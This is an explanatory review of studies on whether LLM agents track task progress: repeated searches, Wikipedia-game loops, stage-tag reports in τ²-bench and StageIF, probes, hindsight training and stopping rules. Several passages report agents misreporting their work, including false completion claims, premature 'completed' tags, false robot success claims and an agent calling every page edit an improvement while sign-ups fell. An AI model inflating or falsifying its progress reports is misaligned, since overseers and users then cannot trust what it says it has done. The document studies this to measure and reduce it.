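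In an April 2026 test of 13 models, GPT-4.1 made an exploration error on 29.7% of the steps where exploring was appropriate, and an exploitation error on 16.0% of the steps where it could have acted on what it knew. When either kind of action would have been appropriate, a bad move counts towards both rates. The exploitation rate comes closer to measuring poor progress awareness, because it concerns subgoals the agent had already found and could complete.

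The logarithm of a model's exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. The task's design partly explains this result, because an agent can't complete a subgoal it never finds, and an agent that finds few subgoals has few chances to neglect one. Park and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these error rates, since each agent's path determines how many exploration and exploitation steps it faces. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so the basic task was no longer hard for that spring's strongest models.

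### Searches that turn up nothing new

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search beyond the point at which the model has the correct outcome. They don't try to find that point in each run, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as results come in. Instead they compare total cost with total correctness, using a measure called tokens per correctness:

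TPC = Σ cost(q) / Σ correct(q), where cost(q) = g + 0.25x + 500s

For each question q, the model writes g tokens, reads x tokens and runs s searches. Half of the test's 1,188 questions are unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" The model should decline to answer these, so it should usually stop before its first search.

Xie and colleagues raised the search limit of OpenAI's o4-mini step by step from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell, and cost per correct outcome kept rising. The later searches were not necessarily all redundant, since they may have corrected some answers and spoiled others, leaving the average flat.

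Across nine models, adding a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of the drop in refusals came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the harm to refusals looks modest in all of them except Hermes3-3B.

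In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026), Liu and Zhu studied six open-weight agents that answered 830 difficult questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had already marked which documents were relevant to each question. Liu and Zhu judged each search separately by dividing a run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opened before the next. An episode is productive if the agent comes across a relevant document that it hadn't come across in any earlier episode.

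Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes were not productive. In most of these, the search returned no relevant documents. Only 20% to 29% of all episodes returned relevant documents the agent had already come across, which is the closest case to searching for an answer it already has. Even this range may overestimate how often that happens, because agents first see a document as an excerpt. An agent that finds the document again and opens it for the first time may learn something new, but the episode doesn't count as productive.

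Literal repetition was much rarer. Liu and Zhu count a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous query is at least 85%.

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 0.8% |
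| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 0.0% |

The weakest agent repeated itself most, and the strongest did not repeat itself at all. When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question, agents that repeated themselves more were less likely to find a document containing the answer. That link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for which agent was searching, so repetition may be just another trait of a weak model.

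Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. In 48% to 64% of the incorrect runs, the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. Liu and Zhu call the long series of searches in such runs "rational continuation under failed retrieval, not simply a stopping failure". The agent still lacked the answer and needed a better query. One question depended on identifying who wrote a 2020 article. Kimi K2.6 failed to do so after making 90 searches and trying 54 new angles, while GLM 5.1 succeeded in 19 turns.

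Agents that found a sufficient document often carried on too. After the first such find, 57.9% to 74.0% of episodes added no new relevant document. These episodes are more likely to be overshoot, although some were probably attempts to check the answer or settle another clue in the question.

Simple lookups also produce repeats. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a November study of GPT-5, Claude, Qwen and GPT-OSS, 40% of the search sequences for a single item contained more than one web search. For example, GPT-OSS followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Language-model judges decided whether two consecutive queries amounted to the same search. The rate of repeats was 7% when the model called the search tool itself, and higher when it delegated the searching. The judges can catch reworded queries that a count of shared words would miss, which may be one reason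 the rate is higher than most in the table.

### Loops

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model is allowed 30 steps, and at each one it sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has already visited. In the 100 hard games, the shortest route takes seven or eight steps.

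A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of the hard games and won 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% and won 12% of those. (The paper's main text gives 1%, which is too low to fit the model's overall success rate of 18%.) Loops were less common and less damaging in the easy games, where Gemini 3 looped in 13% and won 62% of those.

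This definition of a loop is broad enough to include backing out of a dead end once. A lost game also always lasts the full 30 steps, which leaves more time to revisit something. Both facts strengthen the link between looping and losing. Ye and colleagues use a stricter definition for search agents, counting a run as ending in a loop only if at least its last three calls are near-duplicates. In the Wikipedia game, the number of visits to the most visited page is more informative. On the hard games it averaged 7.1 for GPT-5 Nano and 6.2 for Kimi K2, far more than backing out of a dead end would require.

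In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village, but from step 8 to step 30 it went back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, with only three brief detours. In another game, it followed the link from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15, giving much the same argument each time. Its reasoning at step 26 mentioned the loop, and it then chose "Ephesus" and went on to win.

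Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games by each model and found that Gemini 3 looped in 66% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. In nearly all of the games with loops, the model's written reasoning included a statement that it had returned to an earlier page, yet it often kept alternating between the same pages until its steps ran out. The loops all occurred before the model reached the target, and it could not continue past that point because the harness ends the game there.

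### An earlier taxonomy and the newest models

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) classifies failures in systems of several cooperating agents. The researchers studied five frameworks on 150 tasks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). These include step repetition and, separately, unawareness of termination conditions, in which an agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete. The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

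*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the taxonomy to label the failures of agents that carry out investigations. It lists a prevalence of 15.7% for step repetition, 12.4% for unawareness of termination conditions and 6.2% for stopping too early. Step repetition was a poor sign of failure, appearing in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring.

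I found no rates of redundant calls or of continuing past the stopping point for the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. The nearest figures come from robotics. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots on 700 task instances in two ways. The model either called tools and waited for each result, or wrote short programs that could check a result and retry without calling the model again. The programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. On the tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved both ways, they cut the average number of calls to the model from 17.0 to 8.7.

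This doesn't mean that half of the original calls repeated finished work, since a program can combine several necessary steps. The totals include any calls the model made after the task had succeeded, but Si and colleagues don't report those calls separately. In the second setup, the harness also checked for success before each robot action and halted the program if the task was done, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have stopped by itself.

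### Why the rates don't reveal the cause

A repeated search, like the address update that an agent sends twice, can have several causes. When gpt-oss-120b sends two nearly identical queries in a row, it may have overlooked the first results, copied its own previous query or learned in training to search more. Counting repeated queries doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Comparing successful and failed runs doesn't show whether repetition causes failure. Repetition can use up the steps an agent needs, but an agent that is failing for some other reason also runs longer and has more chances to repeat itself. Liu and Zhu therefore treat long searches as at least partly a symptom of failure.

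The prompt in the Wikipedia game lists every page the model has visited, so a missing record can't explain the model's loops. The model may have failed to use the list, or it may have used the list and seen no better link.

Park and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by changing the harness and keeping the model the same. Normally the agent had to reconstruct the state of the map and the subgoals from its history, but the modified harness supplied an explicit summary. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, its exploration errors fell from 29.7% to 5.3%, and its exploitation errors fell from 16.0% to 4.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The history already contained the information the agent needed, so much of the difficulty was in extracting it. But a summary both reminds the model of what it has seen and saves it from deducing which cells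 and subgoals remain, and the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

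## Whether agents can report how far a task has got

Park and colleagues' modified harness gave the agent a summary of where the task stood. Many harnesses instead prompt the agent to report its progress. A progress report is the agent's statement of how far the task has got, such as a ticked item in a plan, a percentage or a message that the work is done. It is accurate if it matches the state of the environment when the agent makes it.

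An agent can misreport its work even when it completes the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which checks agents' claims against what the agents did, confirmed 17 false claims of completion by Claude Opus and 55 by Claude Sonnet. Every model it tested made some of these claims in runs that passed in full.

One version of a model can complete fewer tasks than another yet report completion correctly more often. In Chen and colleagues' simulated house, the standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B achieved the required state in 39.2% of episodes but closed with a correct report in only 18.9%. The version that reasons before answering achieved the state in only 30.7% but closed correctly in 26.4%. When they added feedback on the agents' actions, models generally completed more tasks, but some still failed to report completion correctly, so missing evidence explains only some of the bad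 reports.

### Stage reports in customer support

Those reports come at the end of a task. Wang and colleagues tested reports throughout by adding one instruction to the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: the agent is about to act and nothing has changed yet.
- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task isn't done.
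- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

To find the right tag, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so either tag counts as correct before the first change.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks nearly always left the tag out. The other seven supplied it at 93.2% or more of the checkpoints. The table gives the share of correct tags for five of them.

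| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, and under the original strict rules it scored 0% at all three stages. A harness with an equally strict parser would have received no usable report from it, even though it was the best model in the middle of the task.

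GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged their progress reliably at the start and end of the task but were almost always wrong in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage the task had already left. The rest marked completion too early. In two-thirds of the runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 that had at least two mid-task checkpoints, every mid-task tag was wrong. Accuracy also fell over the middle of the task. For GPT-5.5, it dropped from 21.7% in the first fifth of that period to 7.3% in the last. Yet GPT-5.5 completed one task after tagging both of its mid-task messages READY.

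These errors suggest that GPT-5.5 lost track of finished work, but it may instead have been labelling the current fault rather than the whole task. Suppose a customer's phone has two faults, and the agent has fixed one and is asking about the other. POST_OBS describes the whole task, but the agent is also "still gathering information", so NEEDS_INFO describes what it is doing now. If GPT-5.5 was labelling the current fault, its errors should cluster in tasks with several faults, and they do. It got every mid-task tag wrong in 41 of 48 runs on multi-fault picture-messaging tasks, compared with 6 of 16 on simpler service tasks. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to lose track, so this pattern fits both explanations. GPT-6 Astra's perfect mid-task score shows that a model can apply the tags as Wang and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 understood them.

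GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It gave the wrong tag at 70 of 135 checkpoints after completion, each time naming an earlier stage. Eighteen of these errors came after it had transferred the customer to a human, which the benchmark counts as completing the task. Another 42 came before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. In the telecom tasks, customers make many of the fixes on their own phones, so the replay can register success before the agent has evidence of it. At least 60 of the 70 errors therefore have a reasonable explanation, because a transfer doesn't solve the customer's problem and an agent may be right to wait for confirmation. Wang and colleagues found the confirmations by searching for keywords such as "fixed" and "thanks", and they don't conclude that caution caused the errors.

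Results from robotics are consistent with caution about agents' reports of their own success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots and had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one harness and 26.8% in another.

### Reports at fixed points in a scripted task

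In a natural conversation, the later stages of a task also come after more text and offer different actions, so it is hard to tell whether the stage, the amount of text or the available actions affect the reports. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a testbed of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The script stops at five points, and the model writes the next turn. It should report at the four points where it is waiting for information, ready to act, partly finished or finished. At the fifth, it should call a tool without reporting. The agent's earlier turns are fixed text, so an error at one checkpoint can't carry over to another.

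Suppose the agent has moved the meeting but hasn't notified anyone. It should tell the user what comes next and add the tag for an unfinished task. It can fail in four ways:

- It calls the notification tool instead of reporting.
- It writes a reply but omits the tag.
- It writes a malformed tag, for example with the closing part missing.
- It writes a well-formed tag that names the wrong stage.

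The main score at stage z is

θ_z = Pr(M × E × V × F = 1), over checkpoints at stage z where a report is due.

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the product zero. M is 1 if the model writes to the user instead of calling a tool, E if it includes a tag, V if the tag names the right stage, and F if the tag is well formed. A second score, φ_z, leaves out turns with tool calls, which helps to distinguish choosing to act from reporting badly.

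Seven models took part in the main experiment. The table gives θ for four of them.

| Model | Waiting | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

All of the seven models except GPT-5.5 did significantly worse before the task was finished than after. The dip resembles the one in τ²-bench, but its causes were mostly different. In τ²-bench, nearly all of GPT-5.5's mid-task errors were well-formed tags with the wrong stage. In StageIF, such tags lowered the seven models' average score by 13.6 percentage points when one step was done and by less than 2 points elsewhere. Most of the decline in StageIF came from models omitting the tag or making a tool call instead of reporting.

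The two Qwen models failed in different ways. Across all versions of the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B reported correctly at 21.1% of the unfinished checkpoints and 54.6% of the finished ones. Excluding turns with tool calls narrows the gap to 49.0% against 54.6%, so this model failed mainly by calling tools when it should have reported. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the gap stays at 14.3% against 97.7% when those turns are excluded. When this model failed, it usually wrote a reply without the tag.

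The setting also changes which models look reliable. Claude Opus 5 gave the right report at 98.8% of the finished checkpoints in StageIF but at 63.6% of those in τ²-bench. A scripted history that plainly shows every step succeeding may be easier to judge than a live conversation with a customer.

### Whether a wrong report means the agent doesn't know

Many of the StageIF failures behind the low scores are not evidence that agents don't know how far they have got. An agent that skips the report and notifies the participants has broken the reporting rule. But it has correctly acted as though the meeting has moved and the notifications haven't gone out, so it may know how far the task has got. The same behaviour is a more serious error at the ready-to-act checkpoint, where the instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it acts.

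The reporting rule is only one reason that agents act too soon. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule from the prompt, two of nine models wrote to the user at only about half of the unfinished checkpoints. With the rule in place, those rates were 15.8 and 10.3 percentage points lower.

Several experiments tested what would improve the reports. In one, Wang and colleagues put the true stage into the model's context. This should have closed most of the gap between unfinished and finished checkpoints if the models' main problem was working out the stage. For the six models with a clear gap, it closed at most a sixth of the gap, even at the most favourable end of the margin of error. In another version the tag never changed, so the models had no stage to work out. This didn't generally help either, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.8 points.

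A reminder placed just before the model's turn cut the share of omitted tags from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two checkpoints where action was available or pending, but the share of tool calls made instead of reports stayed close to half. On the four models where Wang and colleagues could verify the setting, turning on reasoning mode changed scores by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, far less than the gaps of 52 to 88 points. When told to add a marker only to the final reply, models complied 99.0% of the time. They could therefore remember a reporting instruction to the end of the script, but often failed to apply one while they still had work to do.

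For replies that lacked a tag, Wang and colleagues also asked the models about the stage in a separate question. The models answered correctly in 98.12% of 2,654 requests. The right answer was always that the agent needed more information, so a model that gave this answer by default would have scored 100%. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks, but it still suggests that models can often judge the stage even when they leave out the tag.

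Wrong tags were much harder to correct. In a separate sample of unfinished tasks that models had reported as completed, the models answered "completed" all 820 times when asked the same kind of question. Even with the earlier wrong tag deleted from the history, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. The models either misjudged the task or understood "completed" differently from the researchers, rather than just failing to report a correct judgment.

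In a further experiment, at the checkpoint where one step remained, Wang and colleagues withdrew the tool for that step and told the models that another system would handle it. The step was still undone, but the rate of false completion (declaring a task finished when it isn't) rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. A model might reasonably have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for it to do. The two changes also made models report more often, from 30.7% of turns to 75.8%, which gave them more chances to report wrongly. In a follow-up that tested the changes separately, each increased both reporting and false completion. When several agents share a task, an agent that has handed over the last step may therefore close the task before anyone has done it.

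Wang and colleagues don't claim an internal mechanism for any of these results. The experiments do show that the score isn't a direct measure of knowledge, since supplying the answer hardly improved it. Agents can also make a correct judgment and still take the wrong next step. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that had judged their search results useless usually kept searching.

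Bad reports can still greatly reduce the number of tasks completed if the harness relies on them. In a simulation with eight models, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of ending a session. One harness stopped when the agent reported completion or omitted the tag, and agents completed 40.8% of the tasks. The other required no tags and handed control back to the user when the agent made no tool call, and agents completed 53.8%. In the first, missing tags ended 22.7% of the sessions and premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The stopping rule may not explain the whole difference, because only the first harness gave the agents reporting instructions. In the second, 45.5% of the sessions stalled when the agent wrote to a user who had nothing to add.

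### Looking for progress inside the model

A model's report may be wrong even when the judgment behind it is right, so researchers use probes to look for the judgment before the model puts it into words. As a model reads and writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact, such as the model's next action, from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the fact, but the model may not use that information.

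Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether probes could detect how far three small models had got in solving mathematics problems. They split each model's written reasoning into ten equal parts and trained the probes to predict which part the current token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 21.2% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which was excluded from training.

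Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probe may detect only how much text the model has written and how long such texts usually run. They also define progress at token k of an m-token text as k/m, which limits what the result can show about overshoot. If a model finds the answer at token 600 and writes another 400 tokens checking it, its progress at token 600 is 60%, although the work is finished. Text that only repeats earlier reasoning also counts as progress.

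They also trained the models to print a progress bar as they reasoned. On mathematics problems, the best model's estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points, which was more accurate than estimates based only on position and typical length. During training, they hid a growing share of the model's earlier marks, up to half, to discourage it from just continuing their spacing. So a model can learn to estimate how much of its own text is still to come. That is useful to someone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't show which subgoals are satisfied.

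Changing an internal signal gives stronger evidence than reading it, because it can show that the signal affects behaviour. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning methods, describes work that found that models track their progress internally and used a "Thinking Progress Vector" to control how long they reasoned. This suggests that such a signal can influence when a model stops thinking. However, the work concerns a single stretch of reasoning, without tools or an external environment that could change.

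For agents, the evidence is mostly about the steps they have yet to take. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated towards a goal. A probe predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, against 25% by chance. It predicted the next seven moves exactly in 3.8% of cases from activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.006% of cases, but that is easy to beat if the agent often walks in a straight line. The paper interprets the result as evidence of a coarse plan. Such a plan carries some information about progress, because the number of moves left in this task is closely tied to the distance from the goal.

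None of these probes tests whether a model represents a particular subgoal as satisfied. That would need a separate probe for each condition, such as whether the lamp is on, and each probe would have to be right both before and after the agent acts. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses this design, with one probe per fact about the state, on models trained to produce plans. A convincing test on agents would also have to show that the probes aren't just tracking elapsed time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes a suitable control, comparing its probes for run failure with a baseline that uses only the length of the text and the number of turns.

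### Teaching agents to judge progress in hindsight

Asking an agent to report its progress can also make it worse at the task. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, had agents estimate their progress before each action in WebShop, a simulated online shop. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one example, the agent estimated its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour option for one it had already selected. The estimate went into the prompt for the next action, so the mistake could affect that action.

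Examples of progress judged in hindsight raised success rates, but only by about two points more than examples with random percentages and made-up explanations. Ma and colleagues had each model annotate successful runs from beginning to end, with the outcome known, and then supplied two of these annotated runs whenever the agent made an estimate. Success rose to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. With the random examples, the rates were 57.8% and 45.3%, also above the original rates. The difference is about five of the 256 tasks, in an experiment with two runs per condition. The pilot therefore gives better evidence that naive progress reports do harm than that hindsight improves them.

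Ma and colleagues then built hindsight into training, in a method called RePro:

1. The agent works through a task and writes an estimate of its progress, p̃ₜ, at each step t.
2. When the run is over, the same model reviews the whole run and its outcome and writes a new estimate, pₜ, for every step.
3. Training rewards the agent for succeeding, for steps that raised the hindsight estimate, and for making estimates during the run that agree with the later ones.

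The reward for progress at each step before the last is

β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ), with β = 0.1.

Over a run of T steps, these rewards add up to β(p_T − p₁), because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent whose progress estimate falls and then recovers therefore gets no extra reward in total. A redundant call should leave the estimate unchanged and earn no reward, so the method could in principle discourage repetition. This depends on whether the model identifies the call as redundant in hindsight.

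The comparison agents also wrote progress estimates during training but received no hindsight rewards. On WebShop, RePro raised the average success rates of three sizes of Qwen2.5 by 8.98, 11.57 and 5.82 points. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the smallest model's success rate rose from 78.5% to 96.0%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, another Qwen model's rate rose from 74.1% to 81.6%.

The hindsight rewards account for only part of this improvement. Before the main training, the models learned from successful runs annotated by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4. For the middle-sized model on WebShop, the best result was 71.9% without this preparation, 78.9% with the preparation and ordinary training, and 83.6% with the full method, so more than half of the gain came with the preparation. Ma and colleagues measured success and task score, so their results don't show whether the trained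 agents made fewer redundant calls.

It is even less clear whether RePro made the agents' reports more accurate. WebShop provides no correct value for progress halfway through a purchase, so Ma and colleagues measured the difference between estimates in successful and failed runs. For the middle-sized model, the average difference was 1.1 points in the comparison agent and 31.6 with RePro. But the comparison agent made its estimates during the run, while the RePro agent made them in a review afterwards, when it knew the outcome. The model was also told in the review prompt that the last step of a successful run should be near 100%. These conditions would likely produce a larger difference even if the agent's awareness during the run had not improved.

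In one successful purchase, the agent chose a colour and a size, then confirmed both choices again before buying. Its progress estimate correctly stayed at 50% through both confirmations, since they added nothing. In another run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt and put its progress at 100%. It later lowered the estimate, but then returned to 100% and bought the T-shirt. An agent that misunderstands what the task requires can be confident and wrong at every step, and tracking its progress through its own version of the task more accurately won't help. In a third run, the agent recognised that the item it had selected was unsuitable and lowered its estimate to 0%, but never found a better one.

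### Reporting improvement when nothing improves

An open-ended goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a service, gives an agent much more room to mistake activity for progress than a shopper's request, which has an end. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a sign-up page in runs of six cycles and measured the effect of each edit with a simulated group of users. The agent could not see the simulator or its formula. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

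In one run, the agent's first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a reassuring line about other users, an email box and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. It described all six edits as improvements, presenting its predictions as results. The agent had no way to discover that, in the simulation, extra content made the page heavier and put users off. The task also asked for improvements in every cycle, which makes the agent's descriptions unsurprising.

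Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit. When the harness relied on the agent's judgment, it kept every edit, and average sign-ups fell from a peak of 95.0 to 76.7. A stronger model that read the files and the changes was more selective, but 44% of the edits it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Keeping an edit only when the simulator measured a gain produced an average of 113.0 sign-ups. This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per method, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that the stronger model, which like the agent had no sign-up figures, still made frequent mistakes.

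The judge did much better when it was given the criteria for success. In a second task, the page had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now accepted no unproductive edits. The agent's own claims were still unreliable. When the harness relied on them, half of the edits it kept satisfied no additional requirement. After all five requirements were met, the agent went on polishing the wording and adding placeholder text. This is overshoot despite explicit requirements, but the loop was partly responsible because it ran for all six cycles and prompted the agent for another change each time.

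## Why agents that judge correctly still carry on

One explanation for wasted work is that agents fail to act on correct judgments. The best evidence comes from experiments with a broken search tool, which test this well but test less directly whether agents recognise finished work.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents two-hop questions, which require facts from two documents. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish by answering. It could take at most eight actions, including the answer.

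The researchers controlled when the source failed. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless. In some runs the source worked throughout, and in others it failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onwards. The agent could therefore miss answers by giving up at the first bad result, or waste actions by continuing to search a source that would not recover. Even without a working source, it could sometimes answer from what the model had learned in training.

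To find out how the agent judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful. The model could reply only "useful" or "useless". The agent in the real conversation never saw this exchange, so the question couldn't affect the run.

Every model whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded correctly called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. The models weren't simply calling everything useless, since all but one recognised a paragraph with the necessary facts as useful at least 77% of the time when it first appeared. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.

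But the agents rarely stopped. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the other questions, they generally kept searching until they ran out of actions. For the three smaller models, answering after the fifth useless result would have succeeded 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for carrying on.

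Most of the agents also wrote a judgment in their next thought, and these matched those from the copied conversation in 87–96% of the cases checked. This suggests that the models didn't form the judgments only because someone asked. After writing five times that a result was useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 287 questions.

Agents might also have continued because they expected the source to recover. On another copy of the conversation, the researchers asked each model how likely it was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. Llama-3.1-8B didn't, but it still answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

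These counts probably exaggerate the problem. The basic prompt didn't tell agents that they could answer from memory, that they had only eight actions, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent that thought it needed evidence had a good reason to keep looking. The experiments that supplied this information are therefore more revealing than the figure of 1 in 292.

### Measuring what makes an agent stop

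Success rates don't show why an agent stops. Suppose the source returns nothing useful and a model can answer 15 of 100 questions from memory. It will score 15% whether it answers at the sixth action because five results were useless or at the eighth because time is up.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare two groups of decisions made after the same number of results. In the first group, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast, Δ, is the probability of answering in the first group minus that in the second. Δ is positive if an unbroken run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop, and zero if the agent stops at a fixed step or at the deadline, because both groups have reached the same step.

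The calculation combines the differences at each step:

Δ = Σₜ wₜ(aₜ/nₜ − bₜ/mₜ) / Σₜ wₜ, where wₜ = nₜmₜ/(nₜ + mₜ)

t is the number of results seen, from three to six. The first group contains nₜ decisions, and the agent answers at aₜ of them. The second group contains mₜ decisions, and the agent answers at bₜ of them. The weights wₜ are larger for steps with many decisions in both groups.

The following invented counts show how this works for two agents, A and B.

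| Results seen | Agent's judgments so far | Decisions | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All useless | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | An earlier one useful | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | All useless | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | An earlier one useful | 20 | 2 | 12 |

For agent A, the difference is 20% − 10% = 0.10 after four results and 60% − 10% = 0.50 after five. The weights are 7.5 and 10, so Δ = (7.5 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.50)/17.5, or about +0.33. For agent B, both differences are zero, so Δ is also zero.

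Agents A and B each answer after 20% of the unbroken runs of four useless results and 60% of the runs of five. A researcher who looked only at those runs would think the two agents equally responsive to the evidence. The other rows show that B becomes more likely to answer at the fifth result whatever the results contain.

A negative Δ is harder to interpret. An agent that has already found something useful may have enough to answer, so answering more often in the second group can be sensible. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of each further useless result from the effect of earlier useful evidence. For the three smaller models without any help, one more useless result lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

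Δ is also of little use for an agent that almost never answers early, because Δ will be close to zero whatever the agent responds to. Δ is most useful when a change to the prompt or harness gets the agent to stop.

### Telling the agent more

Zhang and colleagues tried several such changes. The table gives Δ for the four open-weight models.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
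|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Displayed count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

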